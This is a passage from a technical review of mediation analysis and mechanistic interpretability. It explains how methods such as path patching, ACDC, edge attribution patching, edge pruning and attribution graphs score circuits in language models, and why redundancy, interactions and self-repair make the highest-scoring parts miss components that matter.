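Variance-component tests avoid this by treating the coefficients β_j as random draws with a mean of zero and testing whether their variance is zero. Opposite signs don't cancel in a variance, and the test estimates only one number instead of thousands. It returns a single p-value, without an effect size or a list of mediators. It also tests only the link from mediators to outcome, so researchers need separate evidence that the exposure changes the same mediators.

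Another option is to add up the squared contributions. This also prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but it gives weak routes very little weight. A hundred effects of 0.01 have the same sum of squares as one effect of 0.1, although their joint effect is ten times as large.

Yang, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of total mediation effect for high-dimensional omics mediators*, instead measure the variation in the outcome that the exposure and the mediators explain in common. R² is the fraction of variation that a regression explains, and their measure is

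R²(mediated) = R²(Y on M) + R²(Y on A) − R²(Y on both)

Yang and colleagues applied their method to 1,711 people in the Framingham Heart Study, with age as the exposure, gene activity in blood as the mediators and systolic blood pressure about six years later as the outcome. The shared variation was 38.1% of the age-related variation in blood pressure. The contributions added up to only 0.8% of the total effect, which they attribute to routes with opposite signs cancelling out. The confidence intervals for both percentages included zero.

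In *A novel statistical framework for meta-analysis of total mediation effect*, Xu and Wei (2024) combined five cohorts with more than 5,800 people and estimated the share more precisely, at 50.3% (95% interval 43.6% to 57.0%). No gene was selected in all five cohorts, but the overall estimates were more consistent. They still varied considerably for a second outcome, HDL cholesterol, where the shared variation was 2.3% in one cohort and 9.1% in another.

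But the R² measure can't reliably distinguish cancelling routes from no routes. Suppose M1 and M2 each equal A plus independent noise, and Y = A + M1 − M2 + noise, where A and every noise term have a variance of 1. The two indirect effects are +1 and −1, and the shared variation is two-thirds of the exposure-related variation. The share is also two-thirds if Y = A + noise, where neither mediator affects Y, because M1 and M2 are noisy copies of A and so still predict Y. If we remove the direct effect from the first model, so that Y = M1 − M2 + noise, the measure is zero even though both routes are strong.

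Variables that the exposure affects but that have no effect on the outcome inflate the measure, so Yang and colleagues try to remove them first. In their simulations, the estimates were too high when they kept every candidate and too low when they used a strict significance filter. The Framingham contributions nearly cancel, so by Xu and Wei's formula the 38.1% mostly reflects how well the selected genes predict age. It is weak evidence that those genes carry the effect of age on blood pressure.

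### Interventional indirect effects

Path-specific effects depend on which mediators affect which others, and researchers can rarely tell this from genomic data. The interventional effects that Vansteelandt and Daniel defined for several mediators in 2017 don't require knowing it.

We measure the effect through M1 by comparing the average outcome when each person's M1 is drawn at random from its distribution under the exposure with the average when it is drawn from its distribution without the exposure. In both cases, we hold everyone's exposure fixed and draw the other mediators from their distribution without the exposure. In practice, researchers make the draws among people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex.

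The causal order of the mediators doesn't matter because M1's distribution already includes any influence from the other mediators, and the others keep their assigned values whatever value M1 takes. The effect through M1 covers every path from the exposure to M1, including those through other mediators, followed by the direct step from M1 to the outcome (*Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis*, 2023). According to *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019), researchers can estimate these effects even if the mediators share hidden causes.

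Each path therefore counts once, toward the effect of the last mediator on it. In the linear example from the previous section, M1's effect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and M2's is (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.25, which includes the path through both. These add up to the joint effect of 0.65, without the earlier double counting.

Drawing M1 separately from the other mediators breaks any dependence between them, so the separate effects may not add up to the joint effect. *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown* (2020) divides the difference into an effect through the mediators' mutual dependence and a remainder. For example, suppose two mediators are each present in half of people with or without the exposure, but the exposure makes them always occur together instead of independently. If the outcome occurs exactly when both are present, its frequency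 rises from 25% to 50%. Neither mediator has become more common, so both separate effects are zero, and the entire increase comes from their mutual dependence.

The remainder covers interactions that don't involve a change in dependence. If the mediators are the two inputs to the AND gate from the previous section, each has a separate effect of zero, and the remainder is the whole effect of 1.

### From people to networks

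Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply interventional effects to neural networks in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. They attach extra layers to a trained network, with one vector for each human concept, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft controller. Following Loh and colleagues (2022), they put the dependence between concepts into a separate residual term. They also train the added layers to make the concepts' contributions sum to their joint effect, so this additivity is not evidence that contributions add up the same way in ordinary networks.

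With one clean and one corrupted prompt, each component has a single value in each run, so there is no distribution to draw from. The mutual-dependence term therefore disappears, and any interaction between the components goes into the remainder. If every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small is a mediator, crediting the last mediator means that a head gets credit only for what it adds directly to the logits. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect object identification circuit would get little credit, because they act mainly through the name mover heads.

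Sampling error is much easier to reduce in a network than in a study of people, because an interpretability researcher can run more prompts while an epidemiologist has to recruit more participants. In the example with a hundred mediators, a hundred times as much data would cut each standard error to 0.001, so every effect would be ten standard errors from zero. The analysis would then miss weak routes mainly because of thresholds and interactions. A researcher who keeps only effects above 0.05 would still discard all hundred mediators, however precise the estimates. More data wouldn't help with interactions either, since each input to the AND gate has a PIE of exactly zero.

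## How are routes scored and selected in a language model?

GPT-2 small has about 9.5 × 10^16 paths, too many to test one by one. Researchers usually score edges (the connections from one component to another) instead and keep the highest-scoring ones. Each procedure discards weak routes at a different step.

### Testing a list of paths

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure how one attention head, the sender, directly affects another component, the receiver. They run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations. They then rerun the clean prompt with the sender set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output, and save what the receiver computes. Finally, they run the clean prompt again with the receiver set to this saved value and measure the change in the logit difference. Freezing the other heads blocks any route from sender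 to receiver through a third head, but routes through MLPs stay open. The change then spreads from the receiver along every route to the output.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the technique to any list of paths. The listed paths receive the clean input and the others receive the corrupted one. This requires a separate copy of the input for each path. For example, a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and skip connections computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. It has four paths, one for each x in the formula, and each x can take a different value. The result is a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense. The researchers report the proportion explained, which is 100% if corrupting the unlisted paths changes nothing and 0% if it does as much damage as corrupting every path under study.

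In the standard account of induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, an induction head takes its query and value directly from single tokens and its key from one previous-token head. When tested on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs, this account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the model's two induction heads. Adding eight routes to the value input, one through each first-layer head, raised the share explained for that input from 64.1% to 86.2%. The same addition to the query input raised its share from 48.7% to 72.6%. With both changes and a similar one to the key input, the whole account explained 48.6% of the heads' effect.

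In path patching, a researcher lists the paths to keep intact and may leave out weak ones. But the test corrupts all the unlisted paths together, so a low score shows their combined effect even if each one's effect is tiny.

### Removing edges one at a time

Someone still has to write the list. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

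1. Take one edge into the current component and replace the value it carries with the corrupted value.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions).
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component.

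Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. (The graph has more edges than the 11,611 counted earlier because each head here has separate query, key and value inputs.)

The threshold τ applies to each removal separately, and the small increases in divergence add up. If each of the roughly 31,900 removed edges had raised the divergence by a hundredth of τ, every edge would have passed the test, but the total increase would have been about 320 times τ. A low threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that the removed edges are unimportant together, so the finished circuit has to be compared with the full model.

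ACDC takes earlier removals into account, because it tests each edge with the edges it has already removed still corrupted. If two edges can replace each other, it may remove the first and then keep the second, so the order of testing can affect which edges it keeps.

### Estimating every edge at once

Testing each edge separately is slow in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

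score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's clean and corrupted outputs, and ∇ᵥm is the gradient of the performance measure m with respect to v's input. In other words, the score is the change that u sends along the edge, multiplied by how sensitive the result is to a small change there.

The estimate can be poor if that sensitivity varies. Suppose the output Y equals M + B, capped at 1, and M and B both go from 0 on the corrupted input to 1 on the clean input. On the clean input, Y is already at its cap, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives both components a score of zero. A later version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over points between the corrupted and clean inputs. The gradient is 1 for the first half of that path and 0 for the second, so M and B each get a score of magnitude 0.5.

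Averaging does not recover the exact effect of noising a component. In the earlier example Y = (M + B)², noising M lowers the output by 5. EAP estimates a drop of 6, while EAP-IG estimates 3, which is halfway between M's NIE of 5 and its PIE of 1. EAP-IG also gives B a score of 6, and the two scores add up to the total effect of 9 because M and B do not feed into each other. In a deep network, the score of each edge along a path includes that path's effect, so summing the edge scores counts the effect more than once.

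EAP scores are better for ranking edges than for measuring their effects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports an R² of about 0.27 between EAP scores and exact patching on one task, which means the scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects. An edge with 10% of the summed scores therefore does not necessarily carry 10% of the effect. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, because it ranked the edges well enough.

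EAP-IG is now a common choice. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used it on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and ten tasks, including grammar, recalling capital cities and tracking objects. They ranked edges by absolute score, so that edges working against the right answer could enter the circuit, and looked for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The average circuit contained 0.71% to 3.00% of the model's edges, depending on the task.

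Hanna and colleagues chose the 85% target to avoid what they call a "long tail" of weak edges. Faithfulness rises quickly with the first edges but reaches 100% only after many less important ones are added. Their circuits therefore show that a small fraction of edges can recover most of the performance, but they exclude much of the tail by design.

A long tail can also come from poor ranking. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, using a Llama model with 386,713 edges. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the scoring method EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges before its circuits did better than randomly chosen ones. They then used a sampling method based on the observation that a circuit found on a paraphrase of a question sometimes works better on the original question. With this method, circuits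 of about 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model, recovered roughly 60% of the performance on an MMLU question. Much of the apparent need for 100,000 edges therefore came from the scoring method, though about 40% of the performance was still missing.

### Learning which edges to keep

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) chooses which edges to keep all at once instead of scoring each one separately. Every edge gets a mask z between 0 and 1, and carries z times its clean value plus (1 − z) times its corrupted value. Training adjusts the masks to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's while pushing the number of edges kept towards a target. A cutoff such as 0.5 then turns each mask into 0 or 1.

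Edge Pruning adjusts the masks together, so it can keep an edge for its effect in combination with others. On an indirect object identification (IOI) dataset with 30 sentence templates, it matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, it found circuits with about 0.04% of the edges (roughly 1,550) that matched the full model's performance on simple logic problems.

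The training objective rewards circuits with fewer edges, which removes weak routes, and the final rounding removes more of them. The result therefore shows that a small circuit can reproduce the behaviour, but not how much the discarded edges contribute in an ordinary run.

### An edge score covers many paths

An edge's score includes every path that passes through it. In GPT-2 small, by the count used earlier, 676 path segments lead from the input to a given head in layer 3, and 1,352 lead from a given head in layer 10 to the output. The direct edge between those two heads is therefore part of 913,952 paths at a single token position.

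Scoring edges instead of whole paths can reverse a ranking. In the invented network described earlier, one path contributes 0.20 and eighty contribute 0.01 each. If all eighty weak paths share an edge that the strong path does not use, that edge scores 0.80 and ranks above every edge used only by the strong path. A method that scores whole paths and keeps those above 0.05 would discard all eighty. Edge scores can therefore preserve weak paths that share an edge, but they don't show whether a high score comes from one path or thousands.

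Two strong edges also don't necessarily form a strong path. Suppose a component M receives separate signals from A and B, then passes A's signal to C and B's signal to D. The edges A → M and M → D both matter, so a circuit diagram made from the highest-scoring edges would show the path A → M → D, even though no signal travels along it.

### Scoring whole paths

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score complete paths from the input to the output. The method, Isolating Path Effects, removes the message that the first component sends to the second, recomputes only the second component, and passes the resulting change to the third. For a path a → b → c, the changes in the components' outputs are

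- Δa = −f_a(x_a)
- Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)
- Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

where each x is a component's normal input. A second version replaces the first message with its value on a corrupted prompt instead of removing it. In both versions, the other paths keep their clean values, so the scores need not add up to the total effect.

There are too many paths to score them all, so Brunello and colleagues build them backwards from the output. They score each partial path and extend it only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer version can't contribute more than the shorter one, which can be false if contributions cancel. If one earlier component contributes +0.5 through a partial path and another contributes −0.5, the partial path may score close to zero, and the search drops both.

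With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in the IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. The component figure doesn't account for extra components the method included, and a low enough threshold would include every component.

Brunello and colleagues also entered the method in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares ways of finding circuits. To do this, they converted the results back into edge scores by summing the scores of the paths through each edge. The table shows how far the circuits' performance is from the full model's, so lower is better. The last column is a multiple-choice task.

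| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (activation version) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Whole paths, removed | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Whole paths, corrupted | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Path scoring matched the best result on GPT-2 but did only somewhat better than chance on Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges in the deeper model. A lower threshold would let it find more, but the computation required grows exponentially. Exact patching also did worse than EAP-IG on Qwen-2.5, so measuring each edge's effect more exactly does not guarantee a better circuit.

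Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to separate the paths for one skill, such as induction, from everything else the model does with a text. They first split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts that add up exactly to its output. An MLP normally processes the sum of the residual stream x and the attention output attn(x), and they rewrite this as

mlp(attn(x) + x) = mlp(attn(x)) + mlp(x) + compensation

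The compensation is the part of the MLP's output that appears only when the two inputs are present together. In the earlier example, the component outputs only the excess over 1, so two inputs of 0.6 produce nothing separately and 0.2 together, and the compensation is the entire 0.2. The sum is exact, but the paths leave out these interactions because the edges in Chen and colleagues' graph do not connect to the compensation terms.

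They then prune the graph with ACDC and assign a path to a skill if, in more than a set share of samples, it appears in the circuit for the original text but not in the circuits for two altered texts that lack the skill. A threshold of 0.6 to 0.7 gave the best trade-off. This rule selects paths by frequency instead of effect size. It would discard a path that had a large effect in 40% of the samples and keep a much weaker one that survived pruning in 80%.

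When Chen and colleagues removed the 325 to 622 paths for a skill, the model kept its original answer in at most 8% of cases. Removing 500 random paths from the circuit left the answer unchanged in 18% to 30% of cases, which supports the selection of the skill paths. But removing just 50 random paths left it unchanged in only 46% to 62% of cases, so the other paths in the circuit mattered too. The skill paths alone cannot reproduce the model's full output, so the usual faithfulness test does not apply to them. Chen and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small.

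### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP layers each do many unrelated things, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces a single output through smaller units called features. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts such as "basketball" or "say a word starting with D". The Anthropic researchers studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A cross-layer transcoder is a network trained to imitate a language model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

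For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the remaining differences by adding error nodes, which supply the part of each MLP's output that the features don't reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph.

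Both corrections hide routes, including strong ones. Error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. Freezing attention removes the reason a head attended to a particular word. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph links the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show that the head attended to the first "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

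To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Let A be the matrix of these shares. A² then contains the summed strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. This includes paths of every length without listing them. Suppose that an output takes 60% of its input from feature F and 40% from feature G, and that G takes half of its own input from F. F's influence on the output is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A feature that acts through many weak paths can therefore still rank highly.

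Influence is a share of the gross contributions, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative edges from cancelling. Routes can still cancel within an edge, because each edge sums all the routes through attention heads between two features before its absolute value is taken.

In tests on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. But the experiments froze the attention patterns, so they did not test the routes that the graph leaves out. Predictions also became much less accurate several layers after a change.

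Path length depends partly on the type of transcoder used to build the graph. For one prompt, an analogy between capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer graph included a path of length seven made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer.

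### How much influence survives pruning

When we trace an output backwards through a network, the influence lost at each step compounds. If we keep enough inputs at each step to cover 90% of the incoming influence, we retain about 59% (0.9⁵) after five steps. To retain 90% after five steps, we would have to keep about 98% at each one.

Following only the strongest input at each step loses far more of the influence. If that input supplies 40% of the influence at each of four steps, the resulting chain carries 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, and the other 97.4% comes through other routes. The chain may not be the strongest path, either. An input with a 40% share that draws equally on ten others leads to paths of only 4% each, while an input with a 35% share and a single source leads to a path of 35%.

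Ameisen and colleagues rank all the nodes by total influence on the output, rather than choosing inputs separately at each step, and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the summed influence. They then rank the remaining edges in a similar way and keep 98% of their influence. These defaults typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs readable.

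Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error nodes, counting pruned nodes as errors. (This differs from the circuit completeness defined earlier.) They give the following scores for one prompt about an acronym.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
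| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes give a score of 0.58, while the next 209 add only 0.29. Influence is therefore concentrated, but the many weaker nodes together still contribute half as much as the first 27. The 0.13 missing at the highest threshold is due to both the pruned nodes and the original error nodes.

A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. In a different example, the completeness score was 0.80 but the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes.

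Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram. The diagram for the acronym "DAG", for example, shows three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. They deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that identify a sum as a maths problem. They do not measure how much of the output the simplified diagrams explain, and the 80% threshold and completeness scores apply only to the larger graphs.

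## Why does picking the largest effect miss parts that matter?

The methods in the previous section all keep the components, edges or whole paths with the largest scores. But a part that matters can still score low because another part does the same job, because it has no effect until other parts are active, or because it works against the answer.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for such parts by ranking each model's attention heads twice, once by natural indirect effect (NIE), measured by noising, and once by pure indirect effect (PIE), measured by denoising. They patched every head directly instead of estimating the effects from gradients, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The two rankings would be identical if the interaction effect (INT = NIE − PIE) were zero for every head.

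### When the rankings disagree

The table shows how closely the two rankings agree in GPT-2 small. A correlation of 1 means they are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
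| Gender bias | One pronoun changes | 0.603 |
| Completing a year | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names replace all the names | 0.509 |

Agreement was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for completing a year in GPT-2 XL.

These correlations include many heads with almost no effect, and a tiny difference can reorder those heads. This may partly explain the gender-bias result, since Jesse Vig and colleagues had found nearly equal NIEs and PIEs on that task. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that the rankings disagree about the most important heads.

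The rankings tend to agree when the two prompts are similar because interactions shrink faster than other effects as the prompts become more similar. The earlier formula for INT multiplies the change in the component's output by the change in everything that bypasses it. If the curvature of the later computation is constant, halving both changes cuts INT to a quarter but only halves an effect proportional to the change. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved only a head's patched value towards its corrupted value, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

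INT is zero at any distance if the later layers add the component's effect to the effect of everything else. This can be true even when those layers are nonlinear. For example, M and B interact in Y = (M + B)² but not in Y = M² + B², which squares each one separately.

Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers, tends to produce additive networks because it stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Researchers use these networks to test circuit-finding methods because they already know the correct circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such networks. A method that ranks components by their individual effects could pass these tests and still fail on a trained language model.

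### Redundant, dependent and opposing heads

To see which heads' ranks differ between the rankings, Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with a sentence that had the same template but different names. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference in GPT-2 small for ten of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the ranks are out of 144.

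| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
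| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Ranking by NIE underrates redundant heads. L9H9 ranks first by PIE but twelfth by NIE, because other parts compensate for most of the lost effect when it is corrupted. L9H6 ranks second by PIE, yet corrupting it in a clean run improves the logit difference. Someone who had only the NIEs would group this name mover with the negative name movers.

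Ranking by PIE underrates heads that depend on others. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are all in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the corrupted sentence has no repeated name for these heads to process. That sentence normally doesn't contain "Mary" either, so the name movers can't copy it even if a restored head directs them correctly. The near-zero PIEs therefore depend on the choice of corrupted sentence as well as on the heads.

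The negative name movers come last in both rankings, so a method that keeps the highest positive effects would discard them. But corrupting one of them, L10H7, changes the logit difference more than corrupting any other single head in the circuit, so a ranking by absolute size would keep it.

L10H7 normally hurts the answer, but its effect also depends on other heads. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, its NIE shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62. Without the three name movers, its NIE becomes +0.27, so it helps the answer instead.

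All these figures are averages. For 22 of the 26 heads, the PIE's standard deviation across sentences is larger than its mean, so a head's rank on a particular sentence can be quite different from its rank by mean PIE.

### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies older philosophical work on redundant causes to neural networks. It starts from the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Suppose that Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks hit it at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither rock counts as a cause under this definition. This is called overdetermination, and it has the same structure as the OR gate from earlier.

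In an example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's hits nothing, though it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption because they contribute little while the main heads are working.

When preemption hides a component, researchers can look for it by ablating the components they already know about and checking whether others become important. They can't start this way with overdetermination if every component involved has a small effect on its own, because they have no known component to ablate first.

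Mueller said in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one still makes a measurable difference. But a search can miss components even when they are only partly redundant. If two components feed a neuron that is close to its maximum, removing either one has only a small effect, and a method that keeps only effects above a threshold may discard both.

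### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads when they ablated the three name movers and GPT-2 small still did the task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup heads' combined direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their normal outputs to prevent this increase, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

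This kind of compensation, known as self-repair, also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalls facts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's score with how much the score dropped when they ablated the layer. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablation can also disrupt later layers, but it was usually smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while most other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less.

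Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

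Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from other components taking over. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 10, and removing it scales up the remaining contributions by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure a rough guide.

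Another part of the self-repair comes from components that were opposing the head. If a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The negative name movers similarly lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to these two heads and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

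The proportions vary between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), ablating ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which components other than copy-suppression heads supplied 0.51. When the researchers ablated twenty or more heads, these other components contributed at least twice as much as the weakening of copy suppression.

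In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude that ablation mostly releases an opposing influence already present in the normal run. They dispute the idea, suggested by the word "backup", that a part switches on when another fails. They moved two name movers gradually from their normal values to their values on a sentence with the names exchanged, and measured how ten later heads responded. A head that switches on would change little at first and then rise. Seven of the heads instead changed in a nearly straight line, contributing more as the name movers' signal weakened. L10H7 responded seven times as strongly as any other head.

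They tested only a few points along the line and acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. But Gong and colleagues' results also suggest a gradual response. The backup heads they studied already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and contributed more as they removed more of the name movers.

Some of the eight supposed backup heads may not be backups. Wang and colleagues found that four of them behave like name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, three of these four (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) did not become more important, with changes in NIE of at most 0.02, while L10H6 gained 0.10. Heads that behave less like name movers gained more, with L10H2 rising from +0.05 to +0.31 and L11H2 from −0.36 to +0.24.

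The result for L9H0 is less surprising than it looks, because ablating the three name movers can't change this head's output. Two of them are in the same layer as L9H0, and the third is in a later one. Wang and colleagues chose heads whose effect passed a threshold after the ablation, so a head could qualify even if its effect hadn't grown.

Self-repair doesn't always cause a search to miss important heads. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components have far larger effects than the rest, so even a large fractional error may not change which components a circuit includes. The risk is greater for borderline components and for heads like L9H6, whose repair is larger than their own contribution.

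### The effect of a group

Circuit researchers usually measure components one at a time but make claims about them as a group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' multi-component theorem relates the two. Let Y(C) be the output of a clean run in which every component in the set C takes its corrupted value, and let Y(∅) be the output of the ordinary clean run. Then

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum covers every component M in C. The second covers every subset T of C with at least two components, and xINT(T) is the cross-interaction that appears only when the whole subset is corrupted together. For two components,

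xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

This is also the amount by which A's NIE changes once B is ablated. It is +1 for the two inputs of an OR gate, because each has a larger effect when the other is ablated. It is −1 for an AND gate, because ablating one input leaves the other with no effect.

All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the S-inhibition heads relying on information from the earlier heads. A linear network can also produce a negative value. In the earlier linear example, the cross-interaction between M1 and M2 is −0.10, equal in size to the effect that their separate scores count twice.

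The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67,108,837 subsets with at least two members, so nobody can measure every cross-interaction. But their sum can be calculated from the published figures. The heads' PIEs add up to 3.51 and their INTs to 2.15, so their NIEs add up to 5.66. Ablating all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, so the cross-interactions must sum to −0.91. Individual terms may be much larger, with the positive and negative ones largely canceling.

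The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is larger:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

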